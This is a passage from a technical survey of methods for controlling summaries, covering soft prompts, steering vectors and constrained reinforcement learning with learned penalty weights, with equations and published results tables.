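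There are other ways to combine soft prompts. In *Mixture of Soft Prompts for Controllable Data Generation*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried five, including placing the prompts one after another, averaging them, and training a small network to weight them. They used prompts weighted by the network to generate training examples for three language-understanding tasks, and got better results than earlier methods in eight of nine subject areas.

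### What trained vectors gain and lose

In Li and Liang's tests, a prefix with 0.1% as many parameters as the model matched full fine-tuning at describing tables of data in words, but did somewhat worse at summarization. On XSum, a collection of 225,000 BBC articles with very short summaries, ROUGE-L was 37.25 with full fine-tuning, 36.05 with a prefix that had 2% as many parameters as the model, and 35.05 with a 0.1% prefix. Prefixes did better than full fine-tuning when there were only 50 to 500 training examples, and when the test topics differed from the training topics. When models were trained on news and tested on sports, ROUGE-1 was 39.23 with a prefix and 38.15 with full fine-tuning.

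Vectors are also easier to optimize than words. Their numbers can change gradually, so gradient descent can improve them in small steps, whereas a word can only be swapped for another. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best hard prompt of limited length is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently. They also proved that for some sets of questions, changing the hard prompt cannot make one fixed model give every possible set of answers. These results concern worst cases, including models constructed for the proof. A user who wants a short summary needs only a wording that works reasonably well. Gradient descent does not guarantee the best vectors either.

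The main disadvantage of soft prompts is that people cannot read them, because a vector that matches no entry in the model's vocabulary has no exact translation into words. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) takes advantage of this by using soft prompts to hide the text of a system's instructions.

Sometimes a model can describe a trained vector in words. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added an invented word to the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3 4B and trained only that word's vector to produce single-sentence answers. When they asked the model for synonyms of the word, its list included "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, though "lack" seems to have little to do with brevity. Such descriptions can be wrong, so Hewitt and colleagues check each one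 by putting it in the prompt in place of the vector.

Soft prompts are also less flexible. A user can write a new number into a hard prompt, but each new soft prompt must be trained on examples. Hewitt and colleagues used 2,100 training examples for each invented word. In *CIE*, Samuel and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem for length by fine-tuning a model to accept any vector between a "low" and a "high" one. If "low" stood for 0 words and "high" for 200, a request for 50 words would use the point a quarter of the way between them. This method controlled length more reliably than prompting alone or a separate signal for each length. However, it changes the model's parameters, which prefix tuning does not.

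### The MACSum comparison

Zhang and colleagues compared hard and soft prompts directly. They used 8,333 human-written summaries, 5,379 of news articles and 2,954 of meeting transcripts. The summaries are labelled for length, extractiveness, specificity (density of detail) and topic, and those of meetings also for speaker. Specificity is measured as a weighted count of verbs, nouns, numbers and all tokens, divided by the number of sentences, so long sentences also raise it.

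All the systems started from BART, a language model then often used for summarization. The hard-prompt system received the labels as text, such as "Length: Long". The soft-prompt system received the summed prefixes for length, extractiveness and specificity. Topics and speakers have no fixed list of values, so for these it received the vectors of the words themselves, in the input layer only. A third system used both kinds of prompt. The baseline's input included the topic and speaker in words, but no information about length, extractiveness or specificity.

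The table gives the results on news. The errors are Control Error Rates, and the slopes are Control Correlations, the average change per step between labels.

| System | Length error | Length slope | Copying error | Copying slope | Specificity error | Topic error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.486 | 0.0 | 1.177 | 0.000 | 0.490 | 0.345 | 0.624 |
| Hard prompts | 0.340 | 31.4 | 0.802 | 0.239 | 0.353 | 0.333 | 0.457 |
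| Soft prompts | 0.475 | 4.7 | 1.111 | 0.055 | 0.466 | 0.471 | 0.631 |
| Both | 0.373 | 25.2 | 1.136 | 0.133 | 0.370 | 0.358 | 0.559 |

Hard prompts had the lowest error on every attribute. Their length slope nearly matched the human slope, which averaged 32.4 tokens per step over individual pairs of summaries. With soft prompts, going from "short" to "long" added only about nine tokens.

Soft prompts had a slightly higher average error than the baseline because they did badly on topic, which the baseline was given in words. Across length, copying and specificity alone, the average error was 0.718 for the baseline, 0.684 for soft prompts and 0.498 for hard prompts, so soft prompts gave a little control over these three attributes. Their summaries also overlapped less with the human-written ones, with a ROUGE-1 score of 26.1, compared with 29.0 for the baseline and 30.0 for hard prompts.

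The hard-prompt system's copying varied too much with the label, with a slope of 0.239 compared with 0.141 for human summaries. The combined system's slope was closest to the human value, at 0.133. But its copying error was barely below the baseline's, so it apparently changed its copy rate by about the right amount from the wrong starting level.

On meetings, the average errors were much closer: 0.458 for hard prompts, 0.487 for soft prompts, 0.528 for both and 0.547 for the baseline. Soft prompts had the lowest copying error, 0.493 against 0.504 for hard prompts, but this is weak evidence of control because their copy rate hardly responded to the label. The slope of copy rate against the label was 0.020 for soft prompts, 0.067 for hard prompts and 0.088 for human summaries. For length, the slope was 42.0 for human summaries, 12.6 for hard prompts and −0.8 for soft prompts, so the soft-prompt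 summaries became slightly shorter when the label called for longer ones.

Zhang and colleagues also had two evaluators judge whether summaries followed each requirement except length. The evaluators rated 30 summaries per domain from each of the human, hard-prompt and combined systems, but none from soft prompts alone. The table shows the share of "yes" answers.

| Requirement | Human | Hard prompts | Both |
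|---|---|---|---|
| News: topic | 83% | 67% | 53% |
| News: extractiveness | 77% | 73% | 60% |
| News: specificity | 80% | 57% | 60% |
| Meetings: topic | 87% | 67% | 60% |
| Meetings: speaker | 80% | 70% | 57% |
| Meetings: extractiveness | 73% | 67% | 53% |
| Meetings: specificity | 73% | 70% | 40% |

Hard prompts beat the combination on six of the seven ratings, and the combination won the seventh by about one summary in thirty. Even the human summaries failed in 13% to 27% of cases, so some of the shortfall probably comes from labels that people interpret differently.

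### Trained weights and the starting checkpoint

Part of the gap may come from how Zhang and colleagues trained the systems rather than from the difference between words and vectors. A hard prompt contains nothing to train, so the hard-prompt system had to learn the labels by changing BART's parameters. Zhang and colleagues say their soft-prompt system follows Li and Liang, who froze the model, but they also say they fine-tuned BART and don't specify whether this applies to the soft-prompt system.

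If they did freeze BART there, the experiment compares retraining a whole model with training a small addition to it. That would fit the low ROUGE score, because a frozen BART could adapt to the annotators' style only through the prefix, while the baseline could change all its parameters.

The combined system is an even less direct test of what vectors can add. On news, Zhang and colleagues started it from the hard-prompt system they had already trained, removed the length prefix, and trained the remaining prefixes with a step size 30 times smaller than the model's. Its good control of length therefore came from the words in the hard prompt.

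Zhang and colleagues suggest a different reason for the gap in length control. They started from a version of BART already trained on CNN/DailyMail, which may have favored hard prompts. To measure the effect of this training, they also tested the hard-prompt system with plain BART as the starting point. On news, the length error rose from 0.315 to 0.361 and the copying error from 0.870 to 1.033. These figures differ slightly from those in the main comparison. On meetings, the length error rose only from 0.454 to 0.469.

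The earlier training clearly helped on news, where hard prompts also had their larger lead. But it changed the length error by only 0.046, about a third of the 0.135 gap between hard and soft prompts. The soft-prompt system started from the same model and might have benefited too, but Zhang and colleagues did not run it from plain BART. The earlier training also does not explain the meeting results, where it made little difference and soft prompts still failed to control length.

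### Changing one attribute changes others

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether attributes interfere with one another. For each attribute, they took 200 test cases, changed that attribute's label at random, and generated new summaries with the hard-prompt system. They then measured how much each attribute differed between the old and new summaries. The label with the largest effect on the other attributes was length on news and extractiveness on meetings. The specificity label had the smallest effect on both. The researchers credit the news result to the system's strong control of length, since a large change in length affects all the other attributes.

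Some of this interference is unavoidable. A longer summary has room for more detail, and a fully extractive summary of a meeting copies the broken sentences of speech. The annotator met one request, for a short but highly specific summary about a campaign, in 13 words, while the hard-prompt system used 15 and the combined system 19. The test probably also overstates interference, because it counts absolute differences. Any rewording changes the copy rate a little, and these random changes add up even if the label has no systematic effect on copying.

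### Trained words in a newer model

Hewitt and colleagues used Gemma 3 4B, which can follow instructions and is about ten times as large as the BART in the MACSum tests. They trained invented words for seven simple requirements and calculated how much of the gap each word closed between the model's normal answers and the training examples. Normal answers averaged 787 words, and the examples of short answers averaged 90. The invented word for short answers closed 105% of this gap, which implies an average of about 55 words. The word for long answers closed only 36% of its gap, which implies an average of about 1,040 words, compared with 1,512 in the examples.

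Ordinary language controlled length as well as the vectors did. When Hewitt and colleagues replaced each invented word with the model's own longer description of it, the descriptions closed 110% of the gap for short answers and 39% for long ones. The vector was much better at getting the model to use the word "like" often, closing 103% of the gap compared with 32% for the description. Vectors also worked far better than ten examples in the prompt, though the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro followed such examples quite well.

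Trained vectors also controlled length better in an earlier experiment. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), a Gemma model never complied when the prompt asked it in plain words to ensure a length of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. Many more answers met the requested length when a trained vector replaced the word "ensure". The rest of the instruction stayed in words, so the prompt was part hard and part soft.

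### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations, the vectors it computes in its layers, while it generates text. Unlike a soft prompt, it can be obtained without gradient descent. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, used 100 pairs of texts for most properties. The texts in each pair differed mainly in one property, such as a positive and a negative sentence on the same subject. They ran both texts through the model, recorded the activations a at the last token in a given layer, and averaged the differences:

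s = average of (a(positive text) − a(negative text))

During generation, they added λs to the activations in that layer. The number λ sets the strength, and a negative λ pushes the text in the opposite direction.

Braun and colleagues compared this method with prompting on summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers, using 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They controlled topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity, so their results cover topic requests but not length or copying.

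Steering had a stronger effect than prompting in small models. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, average sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1 was −0.08 with a neutral prompt, 0.27 with a prompt that emphasized positive outcomes, and 0.79 with steering at strength 2. The topic score rose from 0.14 to 0.16 with a prompt and to 0.25 with steering at strength 2. Prompts were better at making the language more complex. In larger models, the two methods were about equally effective, because prompting improved more with size.

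Prompts had almost no effect on the quality of the summaries, but strong steering damaged it. In a test of readability steering, GPT-5 mini rated summaries for faithfulness to the source and for fluency on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Strength | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

Steering first damaged the text by introducing invented facts that fitted the target. For example, an unsteered summary reported criticism of the airline Finnair over its flights in Ukrainian airspace, but with steering toward positive sentiment at strength 1.5, the summary reported praise for the airline's efforts to reassure passengers. At higher strengths, the text degenerated into repeated words. Larger models could be steered more strongly before their output degraded.

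Combining a prompt with mild steering gave the best balance. In Gemma 3 12B, a suitable prompt and a steering strength of 0.5 shifted average sentiment to about 0.5, which took a strength of about 1.5 without the prompt. Above a strength of 1, however, the combination could harm quality more than steering alone. Braun and colleagues also tried turning steering off at tokens where the activations already matched the target, which reduced the damage but weakened control.

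When Braun and colleagues steered toward one property, the others mostly stayed the same until the text broke down, except that steering toward toxicity also made the sentiment more negative. But they steered only one property at a time, so they did not test the effect of adding several vectors together, which the MACSum soft-prompt system does.

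## The constrained Markov decision process: penalties whose weight is learned

Prompts and trained vectors can make compliant text more likely, but they put no price on violations. Reinforcement learning can do so, most simply through a fixed penalty. Researchers define a cost c that measures how far an output violates the requirement, choose a weight w, and train the model to raise the expected value of

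r − w × c

where r is the reward. With w = 0.5, a summary with reward 0.40 and cost 0.3 scores 0.25.

### Why a fixed weight is hard to choose

If the weight is too small, the model gains more reward from violations than it loses to the penalty. If it is too large, the model gives up a lot of quality to avoid minor violations. The right value is hard to guess because the weight converts between two unrelated scales. For example, a request for 33 to 37 words does not specify how many points of BERTScore to deduct for missing the range.

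A weight that suits one task may also fail on another. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) trained simulated robots to move while keeping average motor torque below 25%. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a swimming robot used 32.8% and broke the limit. The same weight held a running robot to 13.9%, but its reward fell to −0.4, from 2,989.5 without a penalty. When the weight was adjusted during training, the swimming robot used 24.0% and earned a reward of 72.7. The running robot used 26.7%, slightly over the limit, and earned 1,547.1.

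Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, compared fixed and learned weights on a classifier that had to give one of its two classes an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a learned weight, and the classifier reached the target with 15 of them. The learned weight gave 84% accuracy at the target, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to it. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might have found a suitable fixed weight.

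Such a search is orderly because raising the weight never raises the average cost of the best policy. Suppose policy 1 is best at weight w₁ and policy 2 is best at a higher weight w₂. Then r₁ − w₁c₁ ≥ r₂ − w₁c₂, and r₂ − w₂c₂ ≥ r₁ − w₂c₁. Adding the two gives (w₂ − w₁)(c₁ − c₂) ≥ 0, so c₂ cannot exceed c₁. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to divide computing time among mathematics questions. It treats the weight as the penalty for each unit of computation and repeatedly halves the range of possible weights until the average computation used is close to the budget.

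Zhai and colleagues can test a penalty weight almost instantly because they have already measured the accuracy at every budget. When the penalty is part of training, testing each weight requires a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven runs to find a penalty weight that removed about half of a network's parameters.

### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the limit separate from the reward. States, actions and the reward at the end are the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning on text, but each finished output also has one or more costs c₁, …, cₘ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, which holds here because the state contains the prompt and everything written so far. Chan and colleagues state the training problem as:

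maximize E[r], subject to E[cᵢ] ≤ αᵢ for every i

E is the average over articles and the outputs the policy would sample, and αᵢ is the threshold for cost i. The limit therefore applies to the average cost. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) starts with a limit on every output, then replaces it with a limit on the average because the stricter problem is hard to solve with neural networks.

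### Turning the constraint into a penalty

Ordinary policy training raises one number and has no place for a separate limit. Chan and colleagues, following Tessler and colleagues, therefore combine the reward and the constraints in a single function, the Lagrangian:

L(θ, λ) = J(θ) − Σ λᵢ (Cᵢ(θ) − αᵢ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, J(θ) for its expected reward and Cᵢ(θ) for its expected cost. Each multiplier λᵢ acts as the penalty weight for constraint i, but training adjusts it.

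For any fixed multipliers, the highest value of L is at least as high as the best reward that a compliant policy can earn. If a policy complies, each Cᵢ − αᵢ is zero or negative. Multiplying it by λᵢ ≥ 0 and subtracting the result can only add to the reward, so L ≥ J for every compliant policy, including the best one. The maximum of L over all policies must be at least as large again. It is thus an upper bound on the constrained optimum, and the multipliers that make it as small as possible give the tightest bound:

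min over λ ≥ 0 of [ max over θ of L(θ, λ) ]

Suppose a model can write two summaries of an article. Summary A has reward 0.40 and cost 0.3, and summary B has reward 0.35 and cost 0. If the cost threshold is 0, only B complies, so the constrained optimum is 0.35. The Lagrangian is 0.40 − 0.3λ for A and 0.35 for B, and the larger of the two is an upper bound on the constrained optimum. The bound is 0.40 at λ = 0 and 0.37 at λ = 0.1. Once λ reaches 0.05 / 0.3, or about 0.167, the bound equals the constrained optimum of 0.35. Above that value of λ, B has the higher Lagrangian.

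### The two updates

Training alternates between the policy and the multipliers. For each article, the model samples a summary and a program computes its reward and costs. With a single constraint, the updates are:

θ ← θ + η₁ (r − λc − b) Σ ∇log p(sampled token)

λ ← max(0, λ + η₂ (c − α))

The symbols η₁ and η₂ are step sizes, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The first update follows the method of Paulus and colleagues, but compares the baseline b with the penalized reward r − λc instead of the reward alone. The second raises the multiplier when the cost is above the threshold and lowers it when the cost is below. To prove that training converges to a policy that meets the constraint, Tessler and colleagues require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so that the policy can adapt to each penalty before the penalty changes again.

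The baseline reduces noise. Like Paulus and colleagues, Chan and colleagues set b to the reward of the greedy summary, which is called a self-critical baseline. Subtracting b leaves the average update unchanged, because b does not depend on which summary the model samples and the probabilities of all possible summaries y add up to 1:

Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0

In Chan and colleagues' version, b includes the greedy summary's reward but not its penalty. Suppose λ is 0.5 and both summaries have reward 0.40 and cost 0.3. The factor is 0.40 − 0.15 − 0.40 = −0.15, so the update makes the sampled summary less probable even though the greedy one is no better. The average update is still correct, but the baseline offsets none of the variation that the penalty adds, and this omission matters more as λ grows.

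Whether the model learns to prefer summary B depends on how quickly the multiplier rises. Chan and colleagues start their multipliers at 0.01, where A still scores higher, 0.397 to 0.350. Suppose most training outputs comply, the average cost over all articles stays at 0.05, and the multiplier's step size is 0.001. Each update then adds 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 to the multiplier, so it takes about 3,130 updates to rise from 0.01 to 0.167, where training starts to favor B. With a step size of 0.01, it would take about 313. In practice, the cost changes as the policy learns, so the multiplier does not rise at a constant rate.

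### When the relaxed problem has the same solution

The duality gap is the difference between the tightest upper bound and the constrained optimum. It was zero for A and B, but it can be positive. Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and the model can also write summary C, with reward 0.36 and cost 0.15. If the model must always write the same summary, C is the best one that meets the threshold. But no weight gives C the highest score, because C beats A only when λ is above 0.267 and beats B only when λ is below 0.067. The tightest bound is 0.375, at λ = 0.167, so the gap is 0.375 − 0.36 = 0.015.

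The gap disappears if the policy can choose at random. Writing A half the time and B half the time gives an average reward of 0.375 at an average cost of 0.15, which meets the limit and beats C. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is always zero if the policy can be any rule, because mixing two policies can produce every intermediate combination of rewards and costs. The proof requires bounded rewards and some policy that meets every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition).

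A language model cannot represent every conceivable policy, because its parameters link what it does on one article to what it does on others. In 2025, *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) analyzed the gap that this limitation causes. The analysis covers training that also subtracts β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *ConstrainedSQL*, prove a bound of this kind:

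0 ≤ gap ≤ (β + B + B × Σλᵢ) × ν

B is a limit on the size of the reward and of each constraint's margin, and the λᵢ are the best multipliers for a slightly stricter version of the problem. The last factor, ν, is the parameterization gap, which is the largest mismatch, on any prompt, between a policy the problem might require and the closest one the model can represent. If β is 0.1, B is 1, the multipliers add up to 2 and ν is 0.01, the duality gap is at most 0.031. If the model could represent every policy, ν and the duality gap would be zero.

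The bound shows what the gap depends on, but it is hard to compute for a real model because ν covers every prompt and every possible policy. It also requires a policy that keeps every average cost strictly below its threshold. Chan and colleagues set most of their thresholds to zero for costs that are never negative, so no policy can meet this requirement.

A language model may not even reach such a threshold. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that the model's probabilities for the available tokens are always above zero. So if any violating text is possible, the expected cost of sampled outputs also stays above zero. Nothing lowers the multiplier, and every violation raises it. Chan and colleagues observed that the multipliers kept growing during training even as the costs declined.

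The KL term lets us calculate the multiplier each threshold would need. For a given λ, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each text by exp((r − λc)/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often and β is 0.05. To lower the average cost from 0.15 to 0.03, the model must write A only one time in ten, which requires a multiplier of about 0.53. Lowering the average cost to 0.003 requires about 0.93, and no finite multiplier lowers it to exactly zero.

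### Why the last model may not be the best one

A gap of zero means that the bound equals the best achievable reward, but it doesn't guarantee that training ends with a policy that earns this reward. In the earlier example of A and B, with a threshold of 0.15 and no KL term, the best response when λ is below 0.167 is always to write A, which has a cost of 0.3, so the multiplier rises. Above 0.167, the best response is always to write B, which has no cost, so the multiplier falls. At exactly 0.167, every mixture of A and B has the same penalized score, including mixtures that violate the limit. The average cost over many updates can settle at 0.15, but the final model might write only A and exceed the limit.

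In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) found the same difficulty in a patrol problem. An agent must spend at least one-third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in another place. Splitting its time evenly among the three is optimal, but no fixed combination of rewards ensures that the agent learns to do so. They keep updating the multipliers after training and supply them to the policy as part of its state, so that the agent keeps switching its behavior. They prove that its long-run averages then meet the limits. A summarizer that worked this way would write differently depending on how well its earlier summaries had met the constraints.

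With a KL term, each multiplier has a single best policy, but the updates can still overshoot. Li and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a simple system in which x is updated to raise the product xy and y is updated to lower it. With a step size of 0.1, the updates are x ← x + 0.1y and y ← y − 0.1x, both using the old values. The solution is x = y = 0, but if the system starts at x = 1 and y = 0, each step increases its distance from the solution by about 0.5%, and the distance after 100 steps is about 1.64. Standard guarantees therefore cover only the average over training, although developers normally deploy the last model.

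Li and colleagues use "optimistic" updates to reduce this circling. In each round, they compute a provisional policy and provisional multipliers, then use both to make the actual updates. They prove that the last policy approaches the optimum when the model can represent any policy, and approaches a region around it when the policy is a neural network.

Other remedies borrow from control engineering. The standard multiplier adds up past violations, so it can keep growing until the violation ends, and by then it is too large. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) also makes the penalty respond to the current violation and its rate of change, which damps the swings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that also estimates and compensates for disturbances.

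*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) avoids the alternation altogether. Because the KL term gives a formula for the best policy at each multiplier, the upper bound has a formula too:

D(λ) = λα + β × average over prompts of log Σ p₀(y) exp((r − λc)/β)

Here p₀(y) is the starting model's probability for output y. The bound is convex in λ, so it has no false minima, and researchers can find the best multiplier first and then train the model once with that weight fixed. Li and colleagues object that the formula describes an ideal policy that a neural network may not be able to match.

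### ConstrainedSQL

Chen and colleagues applied the method to translating questions into SQL, the language of database queries. The reward is 1 if the query returns the correct result and 0 otherwise. The response must also meet five constraints. It must have the right format, contain a query that runs, and exceed a minimum length. The answer must make up 25% to 75% of the response, and the query at least 25% of the answer. A program scores each constraint as 1 if it is met and 0 otherwise, so a constraint's average score is its compliance rate, which must be at least 95%.

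They trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 5,000 complex examples. The comparison system, SQL-R1, starts from the same family of models but uses a hand-designed reward. The table shows the percentage of correct query results on the Spider and BIRD benchmarks.

| Model and test | SQL-R1, rerun | SQL-R1, as published | ConstrainedSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Spider development set | 79.3 | 78.1 | 82.0 |
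| 3B, Spider test set | 79.7 | 78.9 | 81.3 |
| 3B, BIRD development set | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| 7B, Spider development set | 83.3 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| 7B, Spider test set | 83.2 | 86.1 | 86.7 |
| 7B, BIRD development set | 60.9 | 63.1 | 61.9 |

ConstrainedSQL beat the published results in five of six comparisons, by 0.4 to 3.9 points, and lost the sixth by 1.2. This is good evidence that simple rewards and constraints can replace a carefully designed reward. It is weaker evidence that learning the weights helps, because the two systems also use different rewards. A direct test would keep the reward and constraints the same and compare learned weights with tuned fixed ones.

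### Learning from pairs of answers

For some requirements, such as avoiding harmful content, no simple program can compute the cost, so researchers collect pairs of answers and ask people which is more helpful and which is more harmful. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, uses these judgments to train a reward model and a cost model, then trains the language model with a learned multiplier. Du and colleagues' method needs only two trained models. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

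They first use DPO on the helpfulness judgments to obtain a model with probabilities p_r. They then train the final model, p, on the harmfulness judgments. If p were the best policy for r − λc, the difference in cost between a more harmful answer h and a safer answer s would be:

c(h) − c(s) = (β/λ) × [ log(p_r(h)/p(h)) − log(p_r(s)/p(s)) ]

The formula contains no separate reward or cost model. Training adjusts p so that these implied differences agree with the human judgments. This makes the harmful answer less probable, relative to the safer one, than it was under p_r. Doubling λ doubles the shift that a given difference in cost requires. The method alternates this training with updates to λ.

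In tests on the PKU-SafeRLHF and TruthfulQA datasets, Du and colleagues report a balance of helpfulness and harmlessness at least comparable to that of the best earlier methods. The memory saving matters less for length or copy rate, since a short program can compute them.

### Is there really nothing to tune?

Chan and colleagues argue that their framework avoids tuning penalty weights. By their count, fixed penalties require two weights for length and three each for entities and copy rate, while the constrained version requires only one threshold, for entities.

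A threshold is easier to choose than a penalty weight because it has the same units as the requirement. QA-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and a good summary should score near 1, so Chan and colleagues require an average of at least 0.9. A penalty weight can't be worked out in a comparable way. Ramirez and colleagues add that a threshold makes it easier to see when a requirement has been relaxed. Lowering a required compliance rate from 95% to 90% openly changes the goal, whereas lowering a penalty weight can look like routine tuning.

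But the count doesn't include the scale of the costs or the multiplier's step size and starting value. Suppose a researcher measures a miss in bins instead of tenths, so that every cost is ten times as large. The multiplier then grows ten times as fast and is applied to costs ten times as large, so the penalty grows a hundred times as fast. If the multiplier starts at zero, the switch from summary A to summary B would take about 33 updates instead of 3,333. Chan and colleagues divide the distance between bins by the number of bins to keep the costs from dominating the policy's updates.

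If the model can meet a threshold with some margin, these settings mainly affect how quickly and smoothly training reaches it. With a threshold of zero, the multiplier keeps rising, so the settings also determine how large the penalty is when training stops, and the researcher is still indirectly choosing its weight.

Results differ on how carefully the step size must be chosen. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that learned multipliers were sensitive to the step size on simulated driving tasks, where oscillation disturbed training. In the classifier test by Ramirez and colleagues, only the five smallest of the 20 step sizes failed, because the multiplier grew too slowly. Stooke and colleagues developed a way to make training insensitive to the relative scales of reward and cost, but Chan and colleagues did not use it.

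The claim of "no weights to tune" is therefore too strong, though learned multipliers replace the hardest choice with an easier one. They added only 5.2% and 1.6% to training time in two tests by Ramirez and colleagues. When Chan and colleagues tuned fixed weights on validation data, the results were close to those of learned multipliers in most comparisons. For summaries, learning the weight seems mainly to reduce the number of training runs and to improve the final model modestly at most.

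## Length, entity and copy-rate constraints tested on summaries

Chan and colleagues tested learned multipliers on two small summarizers. The first was a pointer-generator network, which at each step either chooses a word from its vocabulary or copies one from the article. It was trained only on the summarization data. The second was DistilGPT2, a compressed version of OpenAI's GPT-2 that had already been trained on a large body of general text.

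Both models first learned to follow hard prompts by maximum likelihood, much as Fan and colleagues' model had in 2017. A control token stood for the requested length bin or copy-rate bin. For entities, the input included the actual names, such as "Lebron James", where Fan and colleagues had used placeholders. Constrained training followed, so comparing the results before and after it shows what it adds to a hard prompt.

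### Costs and thresholds

The reward was BERTScore, and the costs and thresholds were:

| Requirement | Cost of one output | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Bins between request and output, divided by 10 | 0 |
| Entities | Minus the QA-F1 score | −0.9 |
| Copy rate | Bins between request and output, divided by 3 | 0 |
| No repetition (in all three tasks) | Share of three-word sequences that are repeats | 0 |

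The cost for the entity constraint is the negative of the QA-F1 score, so the constraint requires an average QA-F1 of at least 0.9. A summary one length bin away from the request has a cost of 0.1, and one that copies closely when the user wanted as little copying as possible has a cost of 2/3. A 12-word summary contains ten three-word sequences, so one repeat adds a cost of 0.1. Entity and copy-rate training each needed one more constraint to stop the models from raising their scores without controlling the summaries as intended.

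### Length

For the main length test, Chan and colleagues requested the length bin of the reference summary for every test article in CNN/DailyMail.

| System | Bin % | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator, control tokens only | 74.09 | 35.07 |
| Pointer-generator, with constraints | 94.37 | 39.77 |
| DistilGPT2, control tokens only | 50.74 | 39.28 |
| DistilGPT2, with constraints | 70.13 | 41.72 |

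The pointer-generator's violations fell by more than three quarters, from 25.9% to 5.6% of summaries. DistilGPT2's violations fell by about two fifths, and the model still missed the requested bin in three out of ten cases. Chan and colleagues suggest that DistilGPT2's earlier training on general text made it harder to adapt to a specific bin. The training settings may also have contributed, since the researchers froze four of its six layers during constrained training and started with a step size about a third as large as the pointer-generator's.

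The higher ROUGE scores are harder to interpret because the second stage introduced the BERTScore reward and the constraints together. The study did not include a model trained on the reward alone, which would have separated their effects.

A second test used DUC-2002, whose reference summaries average 113 words, compared with 66 in the CNN/DailyMail training data. The models had to write summaries in length bins 1, 4, 7 and 10 for every article, regardless of the reference's length. All the models, with or without constraints, complied more than 90% of the time for bin 1, which covers summaries of up to 33 words. Constrained training raised compliance by a wide margin in the other three bins, so some of what the models learned about length carried over to a different collection.

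To compare quality at each length, Chan and colleagues cut the generated and reference summaries to the same number of words before computing ROUGE. The pointer-generator's ROUGE-1 rose from 27.93 to 35.30 for bin 1 and from 31.94 to 40.73 for bin 10. DistilGPT2's rose by only 1.9 and 1.2 points.

### Entities

In one example, the constrained DistilGPT2 wrote three summaries of an article about the crash of Germanwings Flight 9525, each for a different requested entity. The summary for the flight said that it had crashed into the French Alps. The summary for the prosecutor Brice Robin included his statement that investigators had used no video footage, and the one for the magazine Paris Match included its claim that a video existed.

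The main test requested all the reference entities at once:

| System | Requested names mentioned | QA-F1 | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator, names in input only | 37.96% | 23.53 | 37.61 |
| Pointer-generator, with constraints | 86.64% | 30.38 | 40.81 |
| DistilGPT2, names in input only | 82.31% | 35.32 | 41.68 |
| DistilGPT2, with constraints | 93.37% | 36.00 | 45.00 |

Both models mentioned the requested names much more often after constrained training. DistilGPT2 improved much less on QA-F1, which tests whether the summary also conveys facts about those names. It mentioned 11 percentage points more of the names, but its QA-F1 rose by only 0.7 points on a 100-point scale.

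Human ratings showed a clearer improvement than QA-F1. Chan and colleagues had three postgraduate students read summaries of 100 articles and rate each summary from 1 to 5 for how well it retained the key information about the requested entities. DistilGPT2's average rose from 3.33 to 3.92, while SD2, an older system designed to answer queries, scored 3.63. Fluency rose from 4.65 to 4.83, and the share of summaries that most raters judged factually consistent went from 68% to 71%. The two measures may differ because human raters can count relevant facts that are missing from the reference summary, while QA-F1 does not.

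News articles tend to name their main subjects early, and 45.6% of the reference entities in the training set occur in the first two sentences, so models without constrained training tended to leave out names from later sentences. Chan and colleagues tested this by separately requesting the names in article sentences 1 to 2, 3 to 4, 5 to 6 and 7 to 8. Constrained training increased the share of requested names that appeared in the summaries for all four groups.

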